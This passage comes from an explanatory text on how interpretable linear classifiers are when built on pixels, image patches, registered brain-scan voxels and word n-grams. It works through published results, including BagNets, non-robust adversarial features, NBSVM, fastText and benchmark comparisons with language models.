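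2. Adjust every patch to the same average brightness and contrast, then "whiten" the patches, which removes the correlations between their pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually very similar, and this similarity would otherwise dominate the next step.
3. Sort the patches into groups with k-means. This procedure assigns each patch to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. The final centres, called centroids, mostly look like short edges at various angles.
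4. Take the patch at every position in a new picture, 27 × 27 = 729 in all, and find the centroid nearest to each.
5. Divide the picture into four quadrants and count how often each centroid occurs in each quadrant.
6. Fit a linear classifier to the counts.

A variant replaces the count with a graded measure of closeness. For each patch, each centroid's score is the patch's average distance to all centroids minus its distance to that centroid, or zero if the difference is negative.

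| Input to the linear classifier | Columns | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3,072 | 37.3% |
| Counts, 1,600 centroids | 6,400 | 68.6% |
| Graded closeness, 1,600 centroids | 6,400 | 77.9% |
| Graded closeness, 4,000 centroids | 16,000 | 79.6% |

The counts are better primitives than pixels. One column might hold the number of patches in the top left quadrant that look most like a particular diagonal edge. A person can picture that, and the number barely changes if the object moves by a pixel or two. But there are 6,400 columns, each with a weight for each of the ten classes, so nobody could read the whole model. The graded version is more accurate but harder to describe, because each patch gives about half of the centroids a positive score.

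Coates and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes partly from the number of columns, not just their meaning. A very large set of nonlinear features makes classes easier to separate, however the features are produced. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) provide good evidence for this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. They skipped the clustering, compared each picture with 60,000 patches taken at random from the training pictures, and reached 86.7% accuracy with a linear classifier. When they replaced the real patches with random noise, accuracy fell by only 8.1 points, to 78.6%. A column that records how closely part of a photograph resembles a square of random noise means nothing to a person, yet a linear classifier on such columns was about twice as accurate as one on raw pixels.

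Even with real patches, the columns in this later method are hard to interpret. The method marks each part of a picture as "near" to 40% of the stored patches, so a single mark conveys very little.

### One blurred template for each class

Johnson (2019), in *Linear Classifiers*, a set of university lecture slides, works through a picture of just four pixels with brightness values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The score for "cat" is

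0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The weights for "dog" give a score of 437.9, so the classifier outputs "dog". Each class has one weight for each pixel value, so anyone can arrange the weights in the shape of the original picture and look at them. The result is a template for the class, and a new picture scores highly if it is bright where the template is bright.

On CIFAR-10, the template for "horse" has two heads because some horses in the training pictures face left, others face right, and a single set of weights has to fit both. The rest of the template is blurry because the same weights also have to fit horses of different sizes, positions and angles. If horses appeared equally often at every position, the template would be uniform and would respond only to brightness, as in the shift proof.

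A template can still be useful. A ship template would probably be mostly blue, which would warn a reader that the classifier relies on the sea. But the reader would learn this from the whole picture, and almost nothing from the weight of any one pixel.

Storing many pictures instead of one template does not remove the problem. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its training pictures and gives a new picture the label of the most similar one. Li, Adeli and colleagues' slides for a Stanford course, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (2026), show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered up, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original when the distance is a sum of pixel differences, though a person would hardly notice the one-pixel shift.

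### Cars and aeroplanes

Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, tested how much of the difficulty of classifying images comes from variation in position, size, lighting and viewpoint. They rendered pictures of many different cars and aeroplanes from 3D models and gave the raw pixels to a nearest-neighbour classifier that measured similarity by correlation. In the easy version of the task, every object had the same position, size, lighting and viewpoint. In the hard version, all of these varied, including rotation in depth. They repeated the tests 100 times with different choices of pictures.

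In the easy version, one training picture of each class was enough for good accuracy. In the hard version it was not.

With one example per class, this classifier is actually a linear model on pixels. Let a be the car picture and b the aeroplane picture, after subtracting the average brightness of each and scaling both to the same contrast. A new picture x correlates better with the car exactly when

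(a₁ − b₁)x₁ + (a₂ − b₂)x₂ + … + (aₙ − bₙ)xₙ > 0

Each pixel's weight is its value in the car picture minus its value in the aeroplane picture. So the experiment shows that a linear model on raw pixels can distinguish cars from aeroplanes using weights from only two pictures, if the objects are aligned.

The two versions of the task used the same kinds of object, the same primitives and the same classifier, so only the variation in position, size, lighting and viewpoint can explain the different results. The oracle mainly restores stability, one of the three tests for a meaningful primitive, because a given pixel now falls on roughly the same part of every car. A single pixel is still not informative alone, since the classifier adds up evidence from the whole picture.

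Cars and aeroplanes also have very different outlines, so telling cats from dogs would probably be harder, even with perfect alignment. Ordinary photographs have no oracle to align them. Aligning a photograph of a car would require first finding the car and working out which way it faces, which is a large part of recognising it.

### Centred digits and registered brain scans

Some images are already aligned, or people can align them without first recognising what they show. MNIST is a familiar example. Its makers scaled handwritten digits to a standard size and centred them in a small grid. Linear models on the raw pixels classify roughly nine in ten of these digits correctly. The middle pixel has a fairly steady meaning in these images. It usually contains ink in a 1 and none in a 0, so a person can understand why its weight favours 1 over 0.

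Medical scans are a more important exception. Before fitting a model, researchers often register brain scans, using software to warp each one to match a standard brain. A given voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, then lies at roughly the same anatomical place in every patient. Further processing can turn its value into an estimate of how much grey matter is there. "Grey matter at this point in the left temporal lobe" is a variable with a stable meaning, much like a blood test result.

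*Application of Generalized Split Linearized Bregman Iteration algorithm for Alzheimer's disease prediction* describes a linear model that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. It has 2,527 weights, one for each voxel, a cube of grey matter eight millimetres wide. The researchers ranked the voxels by weight and added them one at a time until accuracy stopped improving. They then overlaid the weights on an atlas of named brain regions, which would not be possible with the pixel weights for "horse".

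Such maps can agree with medical knowledge. In *Multiparametric computer-aided differential diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia*, the area around the hippocampus strongly influenced the grey-matter classifier. The hippocampus is important for memory, and Alzheimer's disease typically damages it early.

It is much less safe to read the weights one by one. *Regional Grey and White Matter Changes in Heavy Male Smokers* interprets a positive weight as relatively more tissue in patients at that place, and a negative weight as relatively more in controls. This doesn't follow in general, as an example with two voxels shows. Suppose that voxel A contains a disease signal s plus some scanner noise n, while voxel B lies in a region that the disease leaves alone and contains only the noise:

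A = s + n

B = n

The best linear rule is A − B, because subtracting B cancels the noise and leaves s. This gives B a weight of −1. A reader who followed the rule for smokers would conclude that healthy people have more tissue at B, although the two groups do not differ there.

Researchers can correct for this by calculating how strongly each voxel rises and falls with the model's output, which gives an activation pattern. In the example the output is s, so A gets a positive value and B gets zero. *MRI Characterizes the Progressive Course of AD* reports a conversion of this kind for a classifier that predicts Alzheimer's dementia. The converted map is easier to interpret and a better guide to where the disease is, but it is no longer the model's formula. In the example, using the activation pattern as weights would make the output depend on A alone, including its noise.

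Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list correlated inputs, noise and the large number of inputs as well-known reasons why such weight maps are hard to interpret. *Predicting anxiety from wholebrain activity patterns to emotional faces in young adults* adds that researchers cannot keep only the large weights and draw conclusions about particular regions. This rules out dropping the small weights to make the model short enough to read.

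Registration can supply meaningful primitives for images, but it cannot make the weights of correlated primitives easy to interpret, even when the primitives are larger and more familiar brain regions. *Using CT Data to Improve the Quantitative Analysis of 18F-FBB PET Neuroimages* reports a linear classifier with ten inputs, each the measurement for one named region. The frontal region has a weight of 1.10 and the lateral temporal region −1.90, so higher readings in the two count towards opposite diagnoses. The weight for the thalami is 0.29 in one version of the model and −0.16 in another that uses only grey-matter voxels. The ten inputs are as nameable and stable as "age", but their weights depend on one another, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu.

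### Patches as primitives

For ordinary photographs, small patches are a natural candidate for a unit between a pixel and a whole object. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tests how much evidence a patch carries without its surroundings. Its networks, called BagNets, are a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. BagNets use one-pixel-wide filters in place of most of the filters that combine neighbouring positions, so each output depends only on a small square of the picture.

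For each patch p, the network produces 2,048 features h(p), and a linear classifier turns these into a score for each class. The score of the whole picture for class c is the average over all N patches:

score(c) = (1/N) × [w(c)·h(p₁) + w(c)·h(p₂) + … + w(c)·h(p_N)]

The dot stands for a weighted sum of the features. Each term involves only one patch, so each patch's contribution is exact and does not depend on the rest of the picture. This makes the last step very easy to follow, but it also has odd consequences. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the score does not depend on whether a frame connects them.

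They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patches cover only a small part of each one. The usual measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right class is among the model's five highest scores. Thiry and colleagues give the figure for the smallest patches.

| Patch width in pixels | Share of the picture | Top-5 accuracy |
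|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |

With patches 17 pixels wide, the model matches AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. Brendel and Bethge also reduced each score of the 33-pixel model to yes or no, which makes it close to a scoring system where each patch adds one point or none to a class. With a suitable cut-off, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

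Brendel and Bethge also looked up the patches that gave the most evidence for each class. Many of them are easy to recognise:

- For the tench, a large freshwater fish, the best evidence is often fingers in front of a greenish background. People tend to photograph a tench while holding it up like a trophy.
- Text is the main evidence for a book jacket, so the model also finds book jackets on T-shirts and websites.
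- The beak identifies a flamingo, which leads to confusion with storks.
- The edge where a suit meets a neck identifies a bridegroom, although it appears in many other kinds of picture.

The mistakes are often just as easy to understand. In one picture, the model mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of some green cucumber at the top. The patches with the most evidence for apple showed the edges of the cucumber pieces, which look like apple.

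A patch passes more of the tests for a meaningful primitive than a pixel does. People can often name what it shows, it can be informative alone, and the network gives identical patches the same score wherever they occur. But like "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, fingers help predict tench without being a reason to call something a fish. The model's primitives are also really the 2,048 features of each patch, and a person looking at the highest-scoring patches has to guess why those features give fingers a high score for tench. Brendel and Bethge limit their definition of interpretability to the way the model combines evidence from patches.

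Much of the accuracy of BagNets comes from their learned network, which people can't read. Thiry and colleagues also tried their fixed patches on ImageNet and reached 57.6% top-5 accuracy with a linear classifier. BagNets with 17-pixel patches score more than 20 points higher, even though their patches are slightly narrower in proportion to the picture.

Some ordinary networks seem to use evidence similar to what BagNets use. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that kept local details but destroyed overall shapes, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. People found the scrambled pictures much harder. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts of the picture more, so they resemble BagNets less.

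### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, shifted to average zero. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful on unchanged pictures, but its average falls to zero or below under such changes.

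To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

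| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is relabeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must have learned from something other than the visible shapes. The random version is slightly less convincing, because the small changes can also add a little visible evidence for the new class.

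This is a serious problem for any model that puts a readable final layer on a learned encoder. A feature can be informative on its own, and even carry a large weight, without matching anything a person could point to in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They think interpretable models will need human preferences about features built into their training.

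*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how real non-robust features are. The researchers made pictures that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier's training data, and trained encoders on them in four ways. One used labels, and the other three, which included filling in hidden parts of a picture and removing noise from it, did not. They then used a linear classifier to measure how much each encoder had learned, as a fraction of what it learned from normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst result of the four was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. They therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also found that the supposedly robust features gave little protection against attack under other kinds of training, so the two kinds of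 feature are less clearly divided than they first appeared.

The result narrows the original claim but does not overturn it. Networks that learn from labels, including many encoders, can still use patterns that people cannot see. But an encoder that learns without labels may depend on these patterns much less.

When a tiny change fools a network, the cause may be a predictive pattern that people cannot see, or it may only be a fault in that network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit such patterns, called non-robust features, from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that the second kind exists.

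## Linear text classifiers built on words and n-grams

Text resembles a table more than other raw inputs do, since a classifier can have one column per word. Linear models on these columns are old and simple, but on some tasks they still score within a point of large language models.

### Columns and weights

The columns can also stand for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A classifier "on bigrams" normally has columns for single words as well as for pairs. Instead of a 1 or 0 or a plain count, a column may hold a tf-idf value. Tf-idf, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, reduces the influence of words that occur nearly everywhere:

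tf-idf = (occurrences in this document) × log(all documents ÷ documents that contain the word)

With base-10 logarithms and a collection of 2,000 documents, the formula multiplies a word's count by 2 if the word appears in 20 documents and by 0 if it appears in all of them.

The model is an ordinary weighted sum with a threshold and one weight per n-gram, but training methods differ in how they choose the weights. Naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, from how often the n-gram occurs in each class. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, or SVM, adjust all the weights together to reduce errors on the training documents. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, combine the two approaches. They start from the naive Bayes weight, the log-count ratio. For film reviews, let p be one more than the number of positive reviews that contain the n-gram, and let q be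 the same for negative reviews. Let P and Q be the totals of p and q over all n-grams. The weight is then

r = log((p ÷ P) ÷ (q ÷ Q))

The log-count ratio is positive for n-grams that are more common in positive reviews and negative for those that are more common in negative reviews. Adding one to each count avoids division by zero when an n-gram occurs in only one class.

### A film review, worked through

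Suppose the training set has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and P and Q happen to be equal, so that r = log(p ÷ q). With base-2 logarithms, each point means that the n-gram is twice as common in one class as in the other. The new review reads "slow start but a wonderful ending". It contains six words and five bigrams, and with some invented counts, five of these eleven n-grams have a weight other than zero:

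| N-gram | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | p ÷ q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 59 | 119 | 60 ÷ 120 | −1 |
| wonderful | 119 | 29 | 120 ÷ 30 | 2 |
| slow start | 5 | 2 | 6 ÷ 3 | 1 |
| a wonderful | 39 | 9 | 40 ÷ 10 | 2 |
| wonderful ending | 1 | 0 | 2 ÷ 1 | 1 |

The total is 5. The classes are the same size, so the threshold is 0, and the model predicts a positive review because the total is above it. In naive Bayes, a total of 5 corresponds to odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The single words alone would have given a total of 1, or odds of 2 to 1.

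A reader could question several things about these weights. The weight for "wonderful ending" comes from a single training review. "Slow start" has a positive weight although "slow" has a negative one, perhaps because reviewers who mention a slow start often say the film improved later, but seven reviews are too few to be sure. The biggest problem is that the model counts "wonderful" three times, because three columns contain it. Naive Bayes treats these columns as independent evidence, so odds of 32 to 1 are much too high.

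Wang and Manning's combined method, NBSVM, partly corrects this. It multiplies each column by its log-count ratio, fits an SVM to the result, and then moves each SVM weight three quarters of the way towards the average size of the weights. An n-gram's final weight is its log-count ratio times its adjusted SVM weight. Suppose the average size is 1 and the SVM gives "a wonderful" a weight of 0, because the pair adds nothing to "wonderful". The adjusted weight is 0.75, so the pair contributes 1.5 points to the review instead of its full log-count ratio of 2.

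### Where pairs of words help

Wang and Manning's accuracy figures for NBSVM show how much bigrams add on different tasks:

| Task | Single words | With bigrams |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews, positive or negative | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| Full-length IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Newsgroup posts, atheism or religion | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Newsgroup posts, X Window System (display software for Unix) or graphics | 91.2% | 90.7% |
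| Newsgroup posts, baseball or cryptography | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Bigrams improve the sentiment results but not the topic results. Wang and Manning explain this by saying that some topic keywords are enough on their own, whereas sentiment often depends on a modified verb or noun. A post that contains "pitcher" is probably about baseball, whatever the neighbouring words are. Mesnil, in *Naive Bayes SVM*, repeated the IMDB experiment and got 91.55% with bigrams and 91.82% with trigrams, so trigrams added very little. Wang and Manning had found that trigrams made the results slightly worse.

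These scores also help show how often negation matters in ordinary reviews, which the negation proof did not settle. One review in the one-sentence dataset includes the phrase "not an inhumane monster", which is praise made entirely of negative-sounding words. Some researchers had argued that short texts like this needed hand-written rules for reversing the sentiment of a phrase. A system with such rules scored 62.9% on the same dataset, far below the 78.1% that NBSVM reached with single words. The rules evidently lost more accuracy elsewhere than they gained by handling reversals.

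Individual words can help identify spam, just as they help identify topic, because unwanted messages tend to be about a few recurring subjects. *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text*, a 2025 paper, describes decision trees for spam and SMS phishing in which the most influential splits each test for one word or word stem. Spammers who know these words can avoid them, so a word's weight in a spam classifier may not stay useful for long.

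*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) reports similar results on larger datasets with a model called fastText. The model gives each n-gram a short list of numbers, averages the lists over the document and applies a linear classifier to the average. With bigrams, it reached 92.5% accuracy on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, compared with 91.3% for a very deep neural network of the time. Both models scored 95.7% at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. At predicting the exact star rating of Amazon reviews, fastText scored 60.2% and the neural network 63.0%.

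*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that fastText, which looks like a small neural network, is equivalent to an ordinary linear model. Its averaging and multiplication steps are both linear, so they combine into one weight per n-gram for each class. These weights are hard to interpret because many bigrams share them. To save memory, fastText assigns bigrams to 10 million numbered bins by a formula that ignores their meaning, and bigrams in the same bin share a weight, so "wonderful ending" and "tax return" might have the same one. If nine million bigrams fell into the bins at random, about 59% of them would share a bin with at least one other.

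### Comparisons with language models

Language models now outperform linear models on most text tasks, but by very different margins. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared linear models on tf-idf columns with fine-tuned open language models, mostly of seven or eight billion parameters, on 22 datasets. It reports macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per class and averages those scores. Macro-F1 is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced.

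| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Best linear model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736 | Field of a research abstract | 201 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| 20NG | Newsgroup of a post | 96 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| AG News | Topic of a news item | 37 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews | Positive or negative | 132 | 94.9 | 99.4 |
| SST2 | Positive or negative sentence | 19 | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| TREC | Type of answer a question needs | 10 | 68.8 | 96.1 |

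The linear models are nearly as accurate as the language models on long texts about a topic. A 200-word abstract usually contains many of its subject's technical terms, so a linear model can count several of them toward the wrong subject and still classify the abstract correctly. A one-sentence review may contain only one opinion word, and whether the review is positive then depends on how the sentence uses that word.

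The way the text was prepared may partly explain the very low score on TREC. Many programs delete very common words, called "stop words", which often include "who", "where" and "when". These three words are the best single clues to whether a question asks for a person, a place or a time. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) keeps stop words in its linear baseline because "not" and "without" can change what a description of a software vulnerability means.

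Linear models get some of their best results on legal documents. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares SVMs trained on single words with published results for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and related models. On US Supreme Court opinions, the SVM had a micro-F1 score of 78.1, compared with 68.3 for BERT and 76.6 for the best specialised legal version of BERT. Micro-F1 pools all the classifier's decisions before combining misses and false alarms. On two tasks based on European Court of Human Rights cases, BERT led by about seven points, but setting a separate threshold for each label cut its lead to between two and four points.

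Lin and colleagues suggest that the linear models did well because the documents are long enough for their word counts to be informative. BERT was also at a disadvantage because by default it uses only the first 512 tokens of a document. When Lin and colleagues ran it without splitting the documents into segments, it scored 61.9 on one of the human rights tasks instead of the published 71.2. Some of the linear models' wins were therefore against a model that had not seen the whole text.

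The results of more recent comparisons depend heavily on the amount of training data. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used only 500 examples per dataset, 400 of them for training. On AG News, a tf-idf model scored 80.0%, while the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.7% without any training examples. Cunha and colleagues' linear model, which had roughly 100,000 training articles, closed that gap. Neither tf-idf nor the language model did well at sorting online comments into seven emotions, scoring 31.3% and 38.7% respectively.

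Butler and colleagues found the opposite on credit reports written out as text, where tf-idf scored 62.3% and the language model 50.7%, about the same as guessing. The language model labelled most borrowers as risky. The text came from a table, so people had already chosen and named the facts in it.

In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), tf-idf classifiers averaged 89.9% over six tasks, compared with 84.2% for a fine-tuned encoder. The paper warns that the comparison is uneven, because each classifier trained on all the examples for its own task, while the encoder trained on a general mixture with far fewer examples of some tasks. The classifiers used runs of two to five characters as well as words. These fragments can help with misspellings and word endings, but a feature such as "ot g" is hardly more meaningful than a pixel. In *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025), naive Bayes and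 an SVM beat most of the language models on a two-class task but were among the worst on a three-class one.

### Tasks that n-grams cannot handle

A bigram can capture "not funny", but in the sentence "nobody who saw this film with me found it funny", only a ten-word n-gram would include both "nobody" and "funny". A column for that n-gram would be useless, because the same ten words would almost never occur in another review. The model has to score "nobody" and "funny" separately, and "funny" will usually count as praise.

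Irony is harder still, because the clue may not be in the words. "I loved every minute of it, especially the closing credits" reads as a complaint only to someone who knows that the credits mean the film is over. Every n-gram in the sentence could reasonably have a positive weight. A longer n-gram that included both "loved" and "credits" would capture this joke but wouldn't help with other ironic sentences.

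Linear models fail at inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, for a more basic reason. For example, "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed" can each serve as premise or conclusion, which gives four pairs. The model adds a score for the premise to a score for the conclusion, and the total should be high for the two pairs that match and low for the two that conflict. But the matching pairs contain the same two premises and the same two conclusions as the conflicting pairs, so their combined totals are equal, and the model cannot score both matching pairs above both conflicting ones. This argument has the same form as the negation proof, and longer n-grams do not help if each stays within one sentence.

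### Nine million weights

The worked review was easy to check because it had only eleven n-grams, but the model behind it would have far more. *Naive Feature Selection* (Askari, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, 2019) reports that the 25,000 training reviews in the IMDB dataset produce 103,124 columns for single words and 8,950,169 in the version with word bigrams. Reading the weights for the bigram version at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 311 days.

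Even the smaller number depends on decisions that have little to do with meaning. Wang and Manning count about 392,000 words in IMDB, probably because they split the text at spaces, so "ending" and "ending." count as different words.

Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has only 61 weights and constants. A person could work through it with a calculator, but could not work through all nine million weights of the IMDB model.

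The objection is right about the model as a whole, but less so about a single prediction. Lipton notes that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the path one case takes through it, and he suggests treating the two as separate kinds of simulatability. Similarly, an n-gram model can have far more weights than a single prediction uses. An average IMDB review has 231 words, so it uses at most 231 single-word weights and 230 bigram weights. A program can sort these up to 461 contributions by size, and a reader can learn a lot from the first ten. Each contribution is exact, and the reader can see its n-gram in context in the review.

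Some purposes, though, require reading the whole model. To be sure that a hiring model never penalises the name of a women's college, someone has to search all the weights, including those for words nobody thought to check. There is no quick way to find an unexpected word among nine million, although a known one can be looked up in a moment.

### How short the list can be

The usual reply to Lipton's objection is to add a sparsity penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero. The lasso, for example, adds a penalty to the error that is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Askari and colleagues build sparsity directly into naive Bayes. They let a fixed number of n-grams have different rates in the two classes and give every other n-gram the same rate in both. The log-count ratios of those other n-grams are then log 1, or zero, so they drop out of the sum. In an experiment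 that keeps between 0.1% and 10% of the features, the method performs about as well as much slower ones such as the lasso. For IMDB, 0.1% is about 103 single words.

Several results suggest that most columns add little:

- *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews*, a 2019 paper, reports the same accuracy of 79.59% with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 features.
- *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Text Classification* (2018) adds features one at a time on four groups of newsgroup posts. Accuracy was highest with 400 features for religion, 700 for science, 1,100 for sports and 1,500 for computing.
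- *Learning low dimensional word based linear classifiers* (2018) describes a linear model of IMDb reviews with just 100 words. It made fewer errors than models that first compressed the whole vocabulary into blended columns or topics.

*FastText.zip* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), a sequel to the fastText paper, measures how much accuracy falls on eight datasets when the model is cut much further. The researchers removed most n-grams and stored the rest less precisely. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points when the model took up 64 KiB of memory, 1.7 points at 32 KiB and 3.5 points at 16 KiB. Each n-gram needs at least one byte, so the 16 KiB models had at most 16,384 of them. At that size, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on AG News but 7.1 points on Amazon star ratings. As with bigrams, judging fine differences in sentiment took more columns than identifying the topic.

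A list of a few hundred words fits on one page and takes ten minutes to read, but it is far too long to remember. If the list has only ten or twenty words, many documents contain none of them. *FastText.zip* describes large drops in accuracy from this cause and addresses the problem by keeping at least one n-gram from every training document. In the worked review, "wonderful" is the only strong word. If the list left it out, the model would have to classify the review from "slow" alone, or from no words if "slow" were missing too.

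Hand-picked points are not an easy substitute for trained weights either. The 2019 comparison of film review classifiers also tested a simple word list that adds one point for each positive word and subtracts one for each negative word. It classified 64% of reviews correctly. Giving strong words five points instead of one raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but it remained well below that of the trained classifiers.

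### Weights that depend on other weights

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the size and sign of a linear weight as directly indicating a feature's contribution. That is true of the sum the model computes, but a reader may learn little about the word itself from its weight, because words tend to occur together.

Suppose that "effects" occurs only in the phrase "special effects" throughout the training reviews. The columns for "effects" and "special effects" are then identical, so only the sum of their weights affects the fit. If the best sum is 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit exactly as well as 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, and the choice among them depends on the fitting method. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is smallest at 0.5 and 0.5. The lasso penalty is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, and in practice the lasso often keeps one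 column and drops the other. A sparse list is therefore less informative than it looks, since a word may be missing only because a closely correlated word or phrase was kept instead.

Weights can also change sign for good reasons. Suppose "acting" occurs in 100 positive and 160 negative reviews, and the phrase "bad acting" accounts for 10 of the positive and 110 of the negative ones. In a model with only single words, "acting" gets a negative weight. If the phrase has its own column, the weight for "acting" has to fit the other 90 positive and 50 negative reviews, so it becomes positive. Neither weight is wrong, because a weight's meaning depends on what else is in the model, as in Lipton's example of vaccination and flu.

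Researchers have found the problem in real data and proposed different remedies:

- Sharma (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, shows with physics data that weights on strongly correlated inputs can vary widely from one dataset to the next and swing between positive and negative across similar inputs. Ridge reduces the swings, but Sharma still advises caution in reading the weights.
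- *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* (2017) warns that ordinary regression can mislead because word occurrences are highly correlated, and recommends a penalty that also selects words.
- *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (2016) avoids reading the weights at all. It reports how strongly each word correlates with party affiliation by itself.
- *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* (2015) considers allowing only positive weights, because a negative one may not mean that the phrase is typical of the other class.

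The problem may be milder for single words than these warnings suggest, because most words are only weakly correlated with one another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on newsgroup posts and compared how they ranked the words. Only two pairs of words swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons, and the least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell". However, for 60% of individual posts, the most important word was not the same in all 50 models. The models were made of decision trees, so these figures may not carry over to linear ones. Bigrams should be less stable than single words, because every bigram overlaps with the two words inside it.

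### Finding faults in the data

Even an unstable weight can be useful if it leads a reader to suspect a flaw in the model. *FastText.zip* lists the ten words with the largest learned vectors in a model of Amazon reviews. Nine are ordinary terms of criticism, such as "mediocre", "worthless" and "dreadful". The other is "drm", short for digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of games, music and books. Buyers who disliked the restrictions probably gave these products low ratings. If so, the model may predict too low a rating for a review that praises a game for being "DRM-free". A reader can suspect this from the list, without testing the model.

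The word "Posting" in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier was a similar warning. Wang and Manning remove most clues of that kind by stripping the headers from newsgroup posts before training. A reader who finds a suspicious column in a linear model can also delete it, refit the weights and see what the model uses instead.

Researchers can use a linear model in the same way to examine a dataset they intend for larger models. *Forgotten Words* (2026) trains one on transcripts of speech in Filipino and English to test whether words alone, without their order or grammar, can identify dementia. A high score would not prove that the words are symptoms, because the patients and the healthy speakers might, for instance, have talked about different subjects. In that case, words related to those subjects would get large weights, which would reveal the flaw in the dataset. The same flaw could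 affect a neural network without being so easy to detect.

### Which tests words pass

Words and most bigrams are features that people can easily name. A linear classifier can lose this advantage if it instead uses character fragments or bins shared by several terms, which are harder to name.

Whether a word is a stable feature depends on the task. "Pitcher" means nearly the same thing throughout a collection of sports news, and the few posts about jugs do little harm. "Funny" also has a fairly steady dictionary meaning, but negation and irony change what it implies about a film. Bigrams capture negation when the two words are adjacent, as in "not funny", but they add millions of overlapping features.

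Whether a word is informative on its own depends even more on the task. Many words help identify topic and spam, and a smaller number of opinion words help identify sentiment, especially in long reviews. Rudin and colleagues' claim that a word is not useful on its own is too strong for these tasks. It is much closer to the truth for inference between two sentences, where a word in one is evidence only in relation to the other. A sparse list of a few hundred words can therefore be a reasonably transparent model of a document's topic, and a rougher one of whether its author approves, as long as nobody reads a single weight as the effect of a single word.

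## What tokens stand for inside language models

Linear text classifiers mostly use whole words, but language models' tokens are often only parts of words. The tokenizer's vocabulary is based on counts of how often character sequences appear in text.

### Byte-pair encoding

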